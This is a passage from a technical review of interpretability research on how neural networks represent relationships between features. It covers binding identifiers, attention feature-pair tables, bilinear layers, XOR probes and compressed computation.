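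With role matrices, the duplicate entries could also mislead researchers who edit activations. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token, so a "toxic" direction v also appears on the next token as Av. A probe trained on that next token would detect toxic text by reading Av. But subtracting Av might do little to reduce the output's toxicity if the network relies mostly on v to predict the next word. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as speculation, but it could explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for changing it.

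### Binding identifiers in language models

Feng and Steinhardt found evidence of identifiers in LLaMA and Pythia, two families of open language models. In their main task, a text places two people in the capitals of two countries, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. If the text puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the right answer for Bob is Bangkok.

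Feng and Steinhardt used a text that linked two people to two different countries. They first replaced the activations for one country, at every layer, with those for a new country from a different text. The model then gave the new country's capital when asked about the person linked to the original country, and its answer about the other person did not change. So the activations at a country's token hold both the country and some mark of whose country it is. The researchers then altered the model's position signals as if the two countries had swapped places. The answers barely changed, so the mark is not simply the token's position.

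To test whether the mark is an added vector, they wrote the activation for attribute a (here a country) in pair k as

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k) only on the pair. If this is right, the difference b(1) − b(0) is the same for every country, and they could estimate it by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference to the activation for the first country and subtracting it from the activation for the second should exchange their tags. The same method should work for the people. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model still gave the original answer.

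| Edit | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

The metric compares only the two countries in the text, so a score near zero means the model almost always ranked the other person's country higher. Vectors of the same length in random directions had no effect. The last row is the most convincing, because two edits that merely damaged the model would not have cancelled out.

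This is a complete 2×2 experiment, unlike Claflin's clamping or PolySAE's steering. For the first person, the interaction is 0.97 − 0.00 − 0.00 + 0.99 = 1.96, out of a maximum of 2. Each edit only added a fixed vector to an activation, and the interaction arises later, when attention compares the tags. A nearly perfect interaction in the output therefore does not require a product in the activations.

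The success of the averages also shows that the tags are not random, which was Wattenberg and Viégas's worry, because random tags would have averaged out to almost nothing. An SAE could therefore learn the tags as ordinary dictionary entries, at least in short lists.

The tags also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to chance, and put in tags from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 80 percent with tags from a task about fruit, 71 percent with tags from coloured shapes, and 47 percent with tags from short biographies. The task's own tags gave 88 percent and random vectors 31 percent. Many weighted sums of tags also worked, provided that the two sums used were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

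All of this evidence comes from short, formulaic texts. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model did not use identifiers, so identifiers are not the only binding mechanism.

### Longer lists and richer texts

In 2024 Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found that the identifiers encode order. As *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes it, a small subspace of the entity's activation encodes the pair's position in the list, and changing the activation in that subspace rebinds the entity. Researchers came to think that models answer such questions by looking up "the second pair" or "the third pair".

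Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that this fails in longer lists. They designed pairs of texts in which each possible mechanism predicts a different answer:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the last token's activation from the second text into the first, just before the model looked up its answer. If the activation holds a position, the model should answer "jam", which is in the second pair. If it holds the name in the question (the lexical mechanism), the model should answer "ale", which is paired with Ann. If it holds a pointer to the answer itself (the reflexive mechanism), the model should answer "pie".

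All three mechanisms played a part. In a small Gemma model with 20 pairs or triples in the list, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end but explained only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle, where the other mechanisms took over. Many of the remaining errors were answers from neighbouring groups. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that the positional mechanism worked well at the edges of a list and poorly in the middle.

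Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built simple models of the mechanisms and compared their predictions with the language model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model that combined all three mechanisms scored 0.95. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. Blurring that position into its neighbours raised the score to about 0.76 without the other two mechanisms, so much of the old account's failure came from assuming that the language model represents position exactly.

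The lexical mechanism matters most for the question of storage. For it to work, the activation at the token "tea" must contain some information about Tim. That single activation then contains the relationship, perhaps through a role matrix that writes Tim's features along different directions from those at the token "Tim". An SAE might then have one entry for Tim and another for "something that Tim loves".

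In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that give several facts about each thing, such as where a table was made and where a brush was designed. They took the activations for the answers ("Australia", "France") from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Two to five directions were enough to predict both which thing an answer described and which kind of fact it was. Along the top two directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with things on one axis and kinds of fact on the other.

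The model depended on this grid. Moving an activation out of its cell made the model less likely to give the answer, while moving it in random directions had little effect.

Addition would produce a grid. Suppose the first and second things contribute (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the first and second kinds of fact contribute (0, 1) and (0, 2). The four cells are then (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and the interaction is (2, 2) − (2, 1) − (1, 2) + (1, 1) = (0, 0). If the activations had contained a product, one corner would have been out of line. But Dai and colleagues chose the directions that best predicted the two numbers with a linear formula, so an interaction along some other direction would not appear in the plot. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It estimates binding directions from average differences, which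 may miss binding that the model represents nonlinearly.

McCoy and colleagues tested the tensor-product formula more broadly by fitting it to the activations of seven language models. When they replaced the real activations with the formula's output, the models' behaviour changed little. Their most detailed tests used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They also edited the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

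The formula also passed a version of the rare-pairs test. McCoy and colleagues fitted it without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject, and it still worked on sentences that did. So the model seems to use a general rule rather than learn a separate, unrelated direction for every word in every role. An ordinary SAE's list of entries would hide this rule.

This success is some evidence against the idea of a large integration space. In the formula, a word in a given role makes the same contribution whatever the other words are, and no term represents what two words mean together. If a formula without such terms can replace the real activations, joint meanings can't matter much in those tasks. They might matter more in a task that asks how someone feels on hearing a surprise diagnosis.

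Models may also not store a relationship until it is needed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models tend not to keep an up-to-date record of what each box contains as objects move between boxes. When asked about a box, they gather the relevant parts of the text and work out its contents.

### Colour and shape in vision networks

Image classifiers provide better evidence for nonlinear combinations. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, showed 50 objects in 12 colours to five networks trained to name objects in photographs. For each object, they measured how similar each network's activations were for every pair of colours, then checked whether the pattern of similarities was the same for every object.

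If an activation is the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, the difference between a red hat and a blue hat is red minus blue, and so is the difference between a red necklace and a blue necklace. The distances between colours should therefore be the same for all objects. These distances were very similar across objects in the early layers of all five networks but diverged in later ones. Taylor and Xu mainly used correlation, which the shape vector could affect even in a plain sum, but they found the same overall pattern with ordinary distances. The pattern also appeared with silhouettes and with simple bars at different angles.

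Training caused most of the effect, since the divergence was much smaller in 200 networks with random weights. A network trained on pictures with randomised colours and textures showed at least as much divergence as one trained on ordinary pictures, so natural pairings, such as yellow with bananas, were not the cause.

This is evidence of interactions in the activations themselves, and training made them stronger. But each picture contained only one object, so the networks had no binding problem to solve. Taylor and Xu also didn't edit the activations, so we can't tell whether the networks used the interactions to name the objects. Good vision doesn't require such a code either. In an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (2026), Taylor and Xu report that the human visual areas they studied mostly represent colour and form independently.

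Models that handle both images and text seem to use identifiers instead. Assouel and colleagues found that these models link an object's features through location tags that don't depend on what the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of this system. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) attributes errors in one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to interference between objects that share a feature, such as a green L and a green T. This interference suggests that the model has no separate code for every combination of colour and shape, since such a code would prevent it.

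### Order as magnitude in recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. These networks read one token at a time and update a single activation. The smallest ones gave a token the same direction wherever it occurred and recorded its position by how strongly they wrote it. This stores the relationship between a token and its position without extra directions or products.

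For example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and let the first three places have strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA is then

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

while AAB is (1.1, 0.01). To repeat ABA, the network outputs the strongest token, A, and subtracts its contribution, leaving (0.01, 0.1). B is now the strongest, and after it comes the last A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

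They tested three explanations by changing one or more tokens in the activation and checking whether the network produced the altered sequence.

| Numbers in the activation | Separate subspace for each place | Separate subspace for each neighbouring pair | Order as magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

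Only the magnitude explanation fits the small networks. In the largest networks, each place has its own subspace, and the magnitude edit probably works there too because it can scale each number in the activation separately. Networks with 256 numbers in the activation seem to store neighbouring tokens together. This comes close to storing a relationship, but the test doesn't show whether a pair's subspace holds more than the sum of its two tokens.

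The onion is a counterexample to the view that networks represent every concept as a direction, but its activation is still a weighted sum, and only the readout is nonlinear. An SAE with entries for A and B could reconstruct (1.01, 0.1) perfectly. A researcher who took the scores as intensities would then conclude that the text was mostly about A and miss the order, with no reconstruction error to reveal the mistake.

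Csordás and colleagues don't claim that large language models use onion representations. Their networks were small and of a different type, and these representations suit only tasks that retrieve items in sequence.

### Does a binding count as integration?

Of the four places where a network could keep a relationship, these studies most strongly support binding in the activation. Feng and Steinhardt could exchange binding tags without changing the people and countries they linked, so the tags are separate from those features. The model also relies on the tags. This supports the part of Claflin's hypothesis that activations contain more than a list of the concepts present.

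A defender of sparse coding can reasonably reply that a tag meaning "first in the list" is an ordinary feature of a token, with its own direction, and that it adds to the other features in the usual way. On this view, the activations of "Alice" and "France" each contain only identity information, and the relationship arises when attention matches them. Claflin's autoencoder processes one token at a time, so it could detect the tags but not the match. The reply is weaker for the lexical mechanism, in which the token "tea" carries information about Tim, but an additive code with role matrices can represent that too.

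The tags' success across tasks also shows that they differ from what Claflin means by integration. Tags from a task about fruit could link people to countries because they contain nothing about fruit, people or countries. A tag could connect "surprise" to "diagnosis" in one sentence and to "birthday" in the next, but it would not make the first surprise upsetting or the second joyful.

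## Evidence from weights and circuits

A binding tag can link "surprise" to "diagnosis", but something else has to make that surprise upsetting. The main alternative to Claflin's hypothesis is that the weights do this. On this account, a network learns during training which concepts combine and how. When those concepts appear, it combines them and writes the result into the activation as another ordinary feature. Researchers have found relationships of this kind in both attention heads and feed-forward layers, the main components of a language model.

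### A table of feature pairs in every attention head

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and copies more information from the tokens with larger shares. In the standard design,

score = xᵀWz

where x is the activation at the token that receives information, z is the activation at the token that might supply it, and W is a matrix of weights that stays the same for every text. If both activations are sums of features, multiplying out gives

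score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢgⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ)

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the receiving token and gⱼ is the strength of feature j at the supplying token. The number in brackets depends only on the weights and the feature directions. Each head therefore amounts to a table with one number for every pair of features.

Suppose a head's table has 0.5 for "yellow" with "banana". If yellow has strength 3 at the receiving token and banana has strength 2 at the supplying token, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Suppose also that every score starts at 1 and that banana adds 2 whatever the receiving token contains. The four possible scores are then:

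| | No banana | Banana |
|---|---|---|
| **No yellow** | 1 | 3 |
| **Yellow** | 1 | 6 |

The interaction is 6 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, which is the pair's contribution. One activation contains yellow and the other contains banana. Neither has a component for yellow bananas, and only the weights connect the two features.

This mechanism could handle Claflin's example. One head might have a large number for "surprise" with "birthday" and write a joy feature, while another has a large number for "surprise" with "diagnosis" and writes an anxiety feature. The "surprise" feature would have opposite effects in the two texts, even though its direction is the same in both.

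The table also takes little storage. For 50,000 features it has 2.5 billion entries, but a head that works in 100 dimensions builds W from two 100 × 3,200 matrices, which contain 640,000 numbers in total. The drawback, as with a compressed code in the activations, is that features with similar directions get similar entries.

### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic had already used attribution graphs, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, to trace how features affect one another. To make these effects linear, they froze each head's attention weights at their values for the text being analyzed. The graphs could therefore show that information had moved between two tokens, but not why the head attended to those tokens.

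In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer and applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model.

In one case, a model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question matched the fruit, and activated a feature for plausible properties of things, which led to "Yes". Other heads attended to "banana" when the colour did not match, and activated a feature for discordant statements, which led to "No". There was no clear evidence that the model used the more obvious strategy of recalling the colour of bananas and comparing it with the colour in the question.

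Kamath and colleagues then edited the input to these heads at the receiving token, suppressing the yellow feature and adding a red one. Attention shifted from the matching heads to the mismatching ones, and the answer changed to "No". Repeating the edit with a red fruit, such as a tomato, would complete the 2×2 design. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, which suggests that their tables cover more than fruit.

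The knowledge that bananas are yellow was in the weights, and the activation of the feature for plausible properties indicated only that some property fit, not which one.

Another experiment isolated the effect of attention scores more cleanly. In a text about visits to Aunt Sally, the model normally completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues weakened the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at the token "Sally", but only where selected heads used them to calculate scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". The change must have acted through the scores, because all other computations that use the activation at "Sally" still received the original features.

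They had to edit 3 to 10 percent of the heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many edits were enough.

The method explains a head's scores but not its shares of attention, which also depend on competition between tokens. If "banana" and one other token both score 6, each gets half of the head's attention. If the other token scores 8 instead, the share for "banana" falls to 12 percent, although nothing about yellow or banana has changed. Kamath and colleagues can also see the scores at every token, but they have no automatic way to find which scores matter.

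The study also doesn't explain how the model takes position into account. If a text mentions two aunts, for example, the model should presumably give more weight to the more recent one. In many models, the head adjusts W according to the distance between the tokens, so the activations don't contain all the information that determines the score.

The gap most relevant to Claflin's hypothesis appeared in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The model had a "correct answer" feature at "1945", which seemed to come from combining features for that year with features for the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the combination further because SAE reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens. Those errors could contain ordinary features that the SAE missed, but the results don't rule out something else.

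These cases also come from individual prompts, and a head may do other things in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, modelled on existing tools that show when a feature is active across a large body of text.

### Products in feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers combine features within a single token, and the essay *Some additional SAE thoughts* explains why this requires a nonlinear step. Suppose a layer only multiplies the activation x by a matrix M, and a linear probe r can read some property from the result. The probe calculates r · Mx, which equals (Mᵀr) · x, so the probe Mᵀr could already read the same property from x. A linear layer therefore can't make a combination readable by a linear probe if it wasn't before.

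In most models, the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which makes it hard to work out from the weights which features interact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a simpler design, the bilinear layer:

output = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

The layer computes two sets of weighted sums, multiplies them position by position, and uses the matrix P to write the results back. For any output direction u, the size of the output along u is xᵀQx, where the matrix Q depends only on u and the weights. This is called a quadratic form. Written in terms of features, it is

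Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢfⱼ(dᵢᵀQdⱼ)

which is another table of feature pairs, except that both features now belong to the same activation. Bilinear autoencoders use the same algebra, as Dooms and Gauderis explain, but their products belong to a tool that describes the network. In a bilinear layer, the network itself does the multiplying.

Pearce and colleagues simplified each table by finding the eigenvectors of Q, a set of perpendicular directions v with weights λ such that

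xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

For example, let "not" have the direction (1, 0) and "expects a word like bad" the direction (0, 1), and let Q compute their product. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with λ = 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with λ = −0.5. If only one of the features is present, the two terms are 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. If both are present, the terms are 1 and 0, so the output is 1 and the pair of eigenvectors works as an AND gate.

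Pearce and colleagues found a circuit very like this in a six-layer bilinear language model trained on simple children's stories. Features that promoted words such as "bad" interacted strongly with negation features, and the output promoted words such as "good" instead. Neither kind of feature had much effect by itself. The largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite values in the example. Their two eigenvectors predicted the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

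A corresponding output feature did the reverse and made words such as "bad" more likely after a negation. The directions of the two output features had a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they pointed almost exactly opposite ways along one line. After the multiplications, the layer wrote its result along a single direction, as sparse coding predicts.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested output features more broadly in three language models with up to 16 layers. A single eigenvector predicted a feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. A bilinear layer multiplies by design, so the informative result is how few products account for most of each output.

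It is less certain that the result carries over to other models. The gated layers in many leading models also multiply two sets of weighted sums, but they first pass one set through an extra nonlinear function. Pearce and colleagues report that removing this function reduces performance only slightly. Their analysis of language models also took its output directions from SAEs, so it shares some of their problems.

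In ordinary layers, SAE features are often spread over many neurons, and a small change to each neuron has a nearly linear effect, so it is unclear how these features could combine nonlinearly. *Some additional SAE thoughts* considers a feature spread evenly over 100 neurons, each of which receives a tenth of its strength. Making the feature 10 times stronger restores the full nonlinear response, and in general the factor is the square root of the number of neurons. Spread-out features can therefore combine nonlinearly, but fewer of them can be active at once before they interfere with each other.

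### Why probes can read XORs

If layers write the results of combining features as ordinary features, probes should be able to find directions for those results. Samuel Marks tested a case where he expected to find no such direction. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), he gave Llama 2 13B statements about city locations. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained "not". He trained a linear probe to detect the exclusive-or (XOR) of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which is true when exactly one of the two holds.

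A plain sum can't support such a probe. If each feature is 0 or 1, the sum is 0 when neither is present, 1 when one is and 2 when both are, and no single threshold separates the 1s from both the 0s and the 2s. The best available probe detects "at least one" and is right in three of the four cases (75 percent). Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect, both here and for other pairs he chose because their combination had no obvious use.

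This result bears directly on product terms. For two features a and b that are 0 or 1,

XOR = a + b − 2ab

so if linear read-outs can recover a, b and their XOR, another can recover the product ab. Marks's result is therefore evidence that the activation has a component that depends on the pair. But it is awkward evidence for Claflin, because the pairs have no joint meaning. "Alice" and "not" merely appear together, like "fire" and "the".

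Several replies proposed that the XORs are incidental. One suggestion was that a network writes one feature slightly differently when another is present, perhaps because the same attention heads carry both. Suppose the model normally writes "Alice" as (1, 0, 0) but writes it as (1, 0, 0.1) when the statement contains "not". The third number is 0.1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so a probe can recover the product by multiplying that number by 10. Marks found that the XOR accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than either feature did, as this explanation predicts.

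Marks also shuffled the model's weights and trained the probes again. The new probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but did no better than 75 percent on the XOR, so the model's architecture is not enough to explain the result. Hänni and colleagues proved that random layers make pairs of features readable, but their theorem concerns a single, sufficiently wide layer with clean inputs, which is very different from a shuffled 13-billion-parameter model. One commenter passed artificial features through ten random layers and could read the XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

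Marks leaned towards another incidental explanation. The trained model may compute many useful features that each correlate weakly with the XOR, and a probe can add up these weak signals. A different reply suggested that computing many combinations in advance and discarding most of them might be useful, because early layers have no information about which ones later layers will need.

The finding may not generalize. One commenter used a different model, paired "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got at most 75 percent accuracy for the XOR. Another tested the very small model Pythia-70M and got above 75 percent only in the last layer and at one stage of training. None of these tests involved editing the XOR direction to see whether the model uses it.

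### A small network trained on every pair

Adam Newgas's *Compressed Computation* (2025) shows how useful combinations can make useless ones readable. He trained a small network with 1,000 neurons to output the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 on-off inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The trained network connected every neuron to every input, whereas earlier theory suggested a sparse solution in which each neuron connects to only a few. Each connection had one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern.

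For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights for those inputs. The table shows the output of a neuron in each group, ignoring the other inputs and using a constant offset of 0.05.

| Inputs present | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
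| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Averaging over many neurons in each group removes most of the noise from other inputs.

A probe could also read the XOR from the same neurons, even though the network was never trained to compute XORs. Adding the two middle columns, subtracting twice the last one and multiplying by 6.67 gives 0, 1, 1 and 0.

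Newgas's network did not need separate neurons for each pair of inputs, because pairs could share them. Even with 4,950 neurons, one for each pair, it did not form separate circuits. But when about 10 of the 100 inputs were active at once, it began to shift toward cruder solutions, some of which just added the two inputs. The task is also artificial, since no language model has to report every pair of its features.

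A network that needs ANDs for only certain pairs of features can still save neurons by sharing them across pairs. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the number of neurons needed for m chosen ANDs grows roughly as √m × log m. An AND computed in one step can also serve as an input feature for the next. Hänni and colleagues prove that layers of d neurons can carry out a many-step logical calculation of this kind about d^1.5 features wide, provided that few features are active at a time and extra layers clean up the accumulated errors. For d = 3,200, that is about 180,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

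### What happens to a product after one layer

The weights account explains how surprise can have opposite effects in different texts, how a model can check a fact about bananas, and why editing two features can have a joint effect on the output, all without a second space in the activations. But the activations still have to carry some products, because a product computed in one layer can affect the next layer only through them.

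Suppose a bilinear layer reads star at strength 2 and coffee at strength 3 and writes their product along a third direction. The residual stream carries the original features forward, so the activation after this layer is (2, 3, 6), as the product-term version of Claflin's hypothesis predicts. The two accounts agree about this layer, and the remaining question is whether the 6 is then carried forward like any other feature.

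The component would behave like an ordinary "Starbucks" feature that was first computed as a product if other parts of the network could also change it. For example, a later layer might subtract the 6 when the text is about a film star holding a coffee.

In the best-studied circuits, many feature pairs seem to share an output rather than each having a separate code. Several sentiment and negation features feed the same output in the model that Pearce and colleagues studied, and Claude's feature for plausible properties responds to many kinds of match. Later layers can't use either output alone to distinguish the pairs that produce it. Researchers could test other combinations by checking how well the product rule fits in each successive layer. If it fits just after the layer that computes the product and then stops fitting, the product was a step in a calculation. A fit that lasts through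 many layers and holds for many pairs would make Claflin's hypothesis more plausible.

Such a test may be difficult if networks build combinations gradually. *Some additional SAE thoughts* describes a small network that received two inputs and had to produce the right output for each pair. Its error fell steadily across the layers, but most answers became correct only near the end, and no single layer determined any of them. The author does not consider this result decisive. But if large models work the same way, an activation from a middle layer, such as the one Claflin studied, could contain many partly computed combinations that match neither an ordinary feature nor a product of two features.
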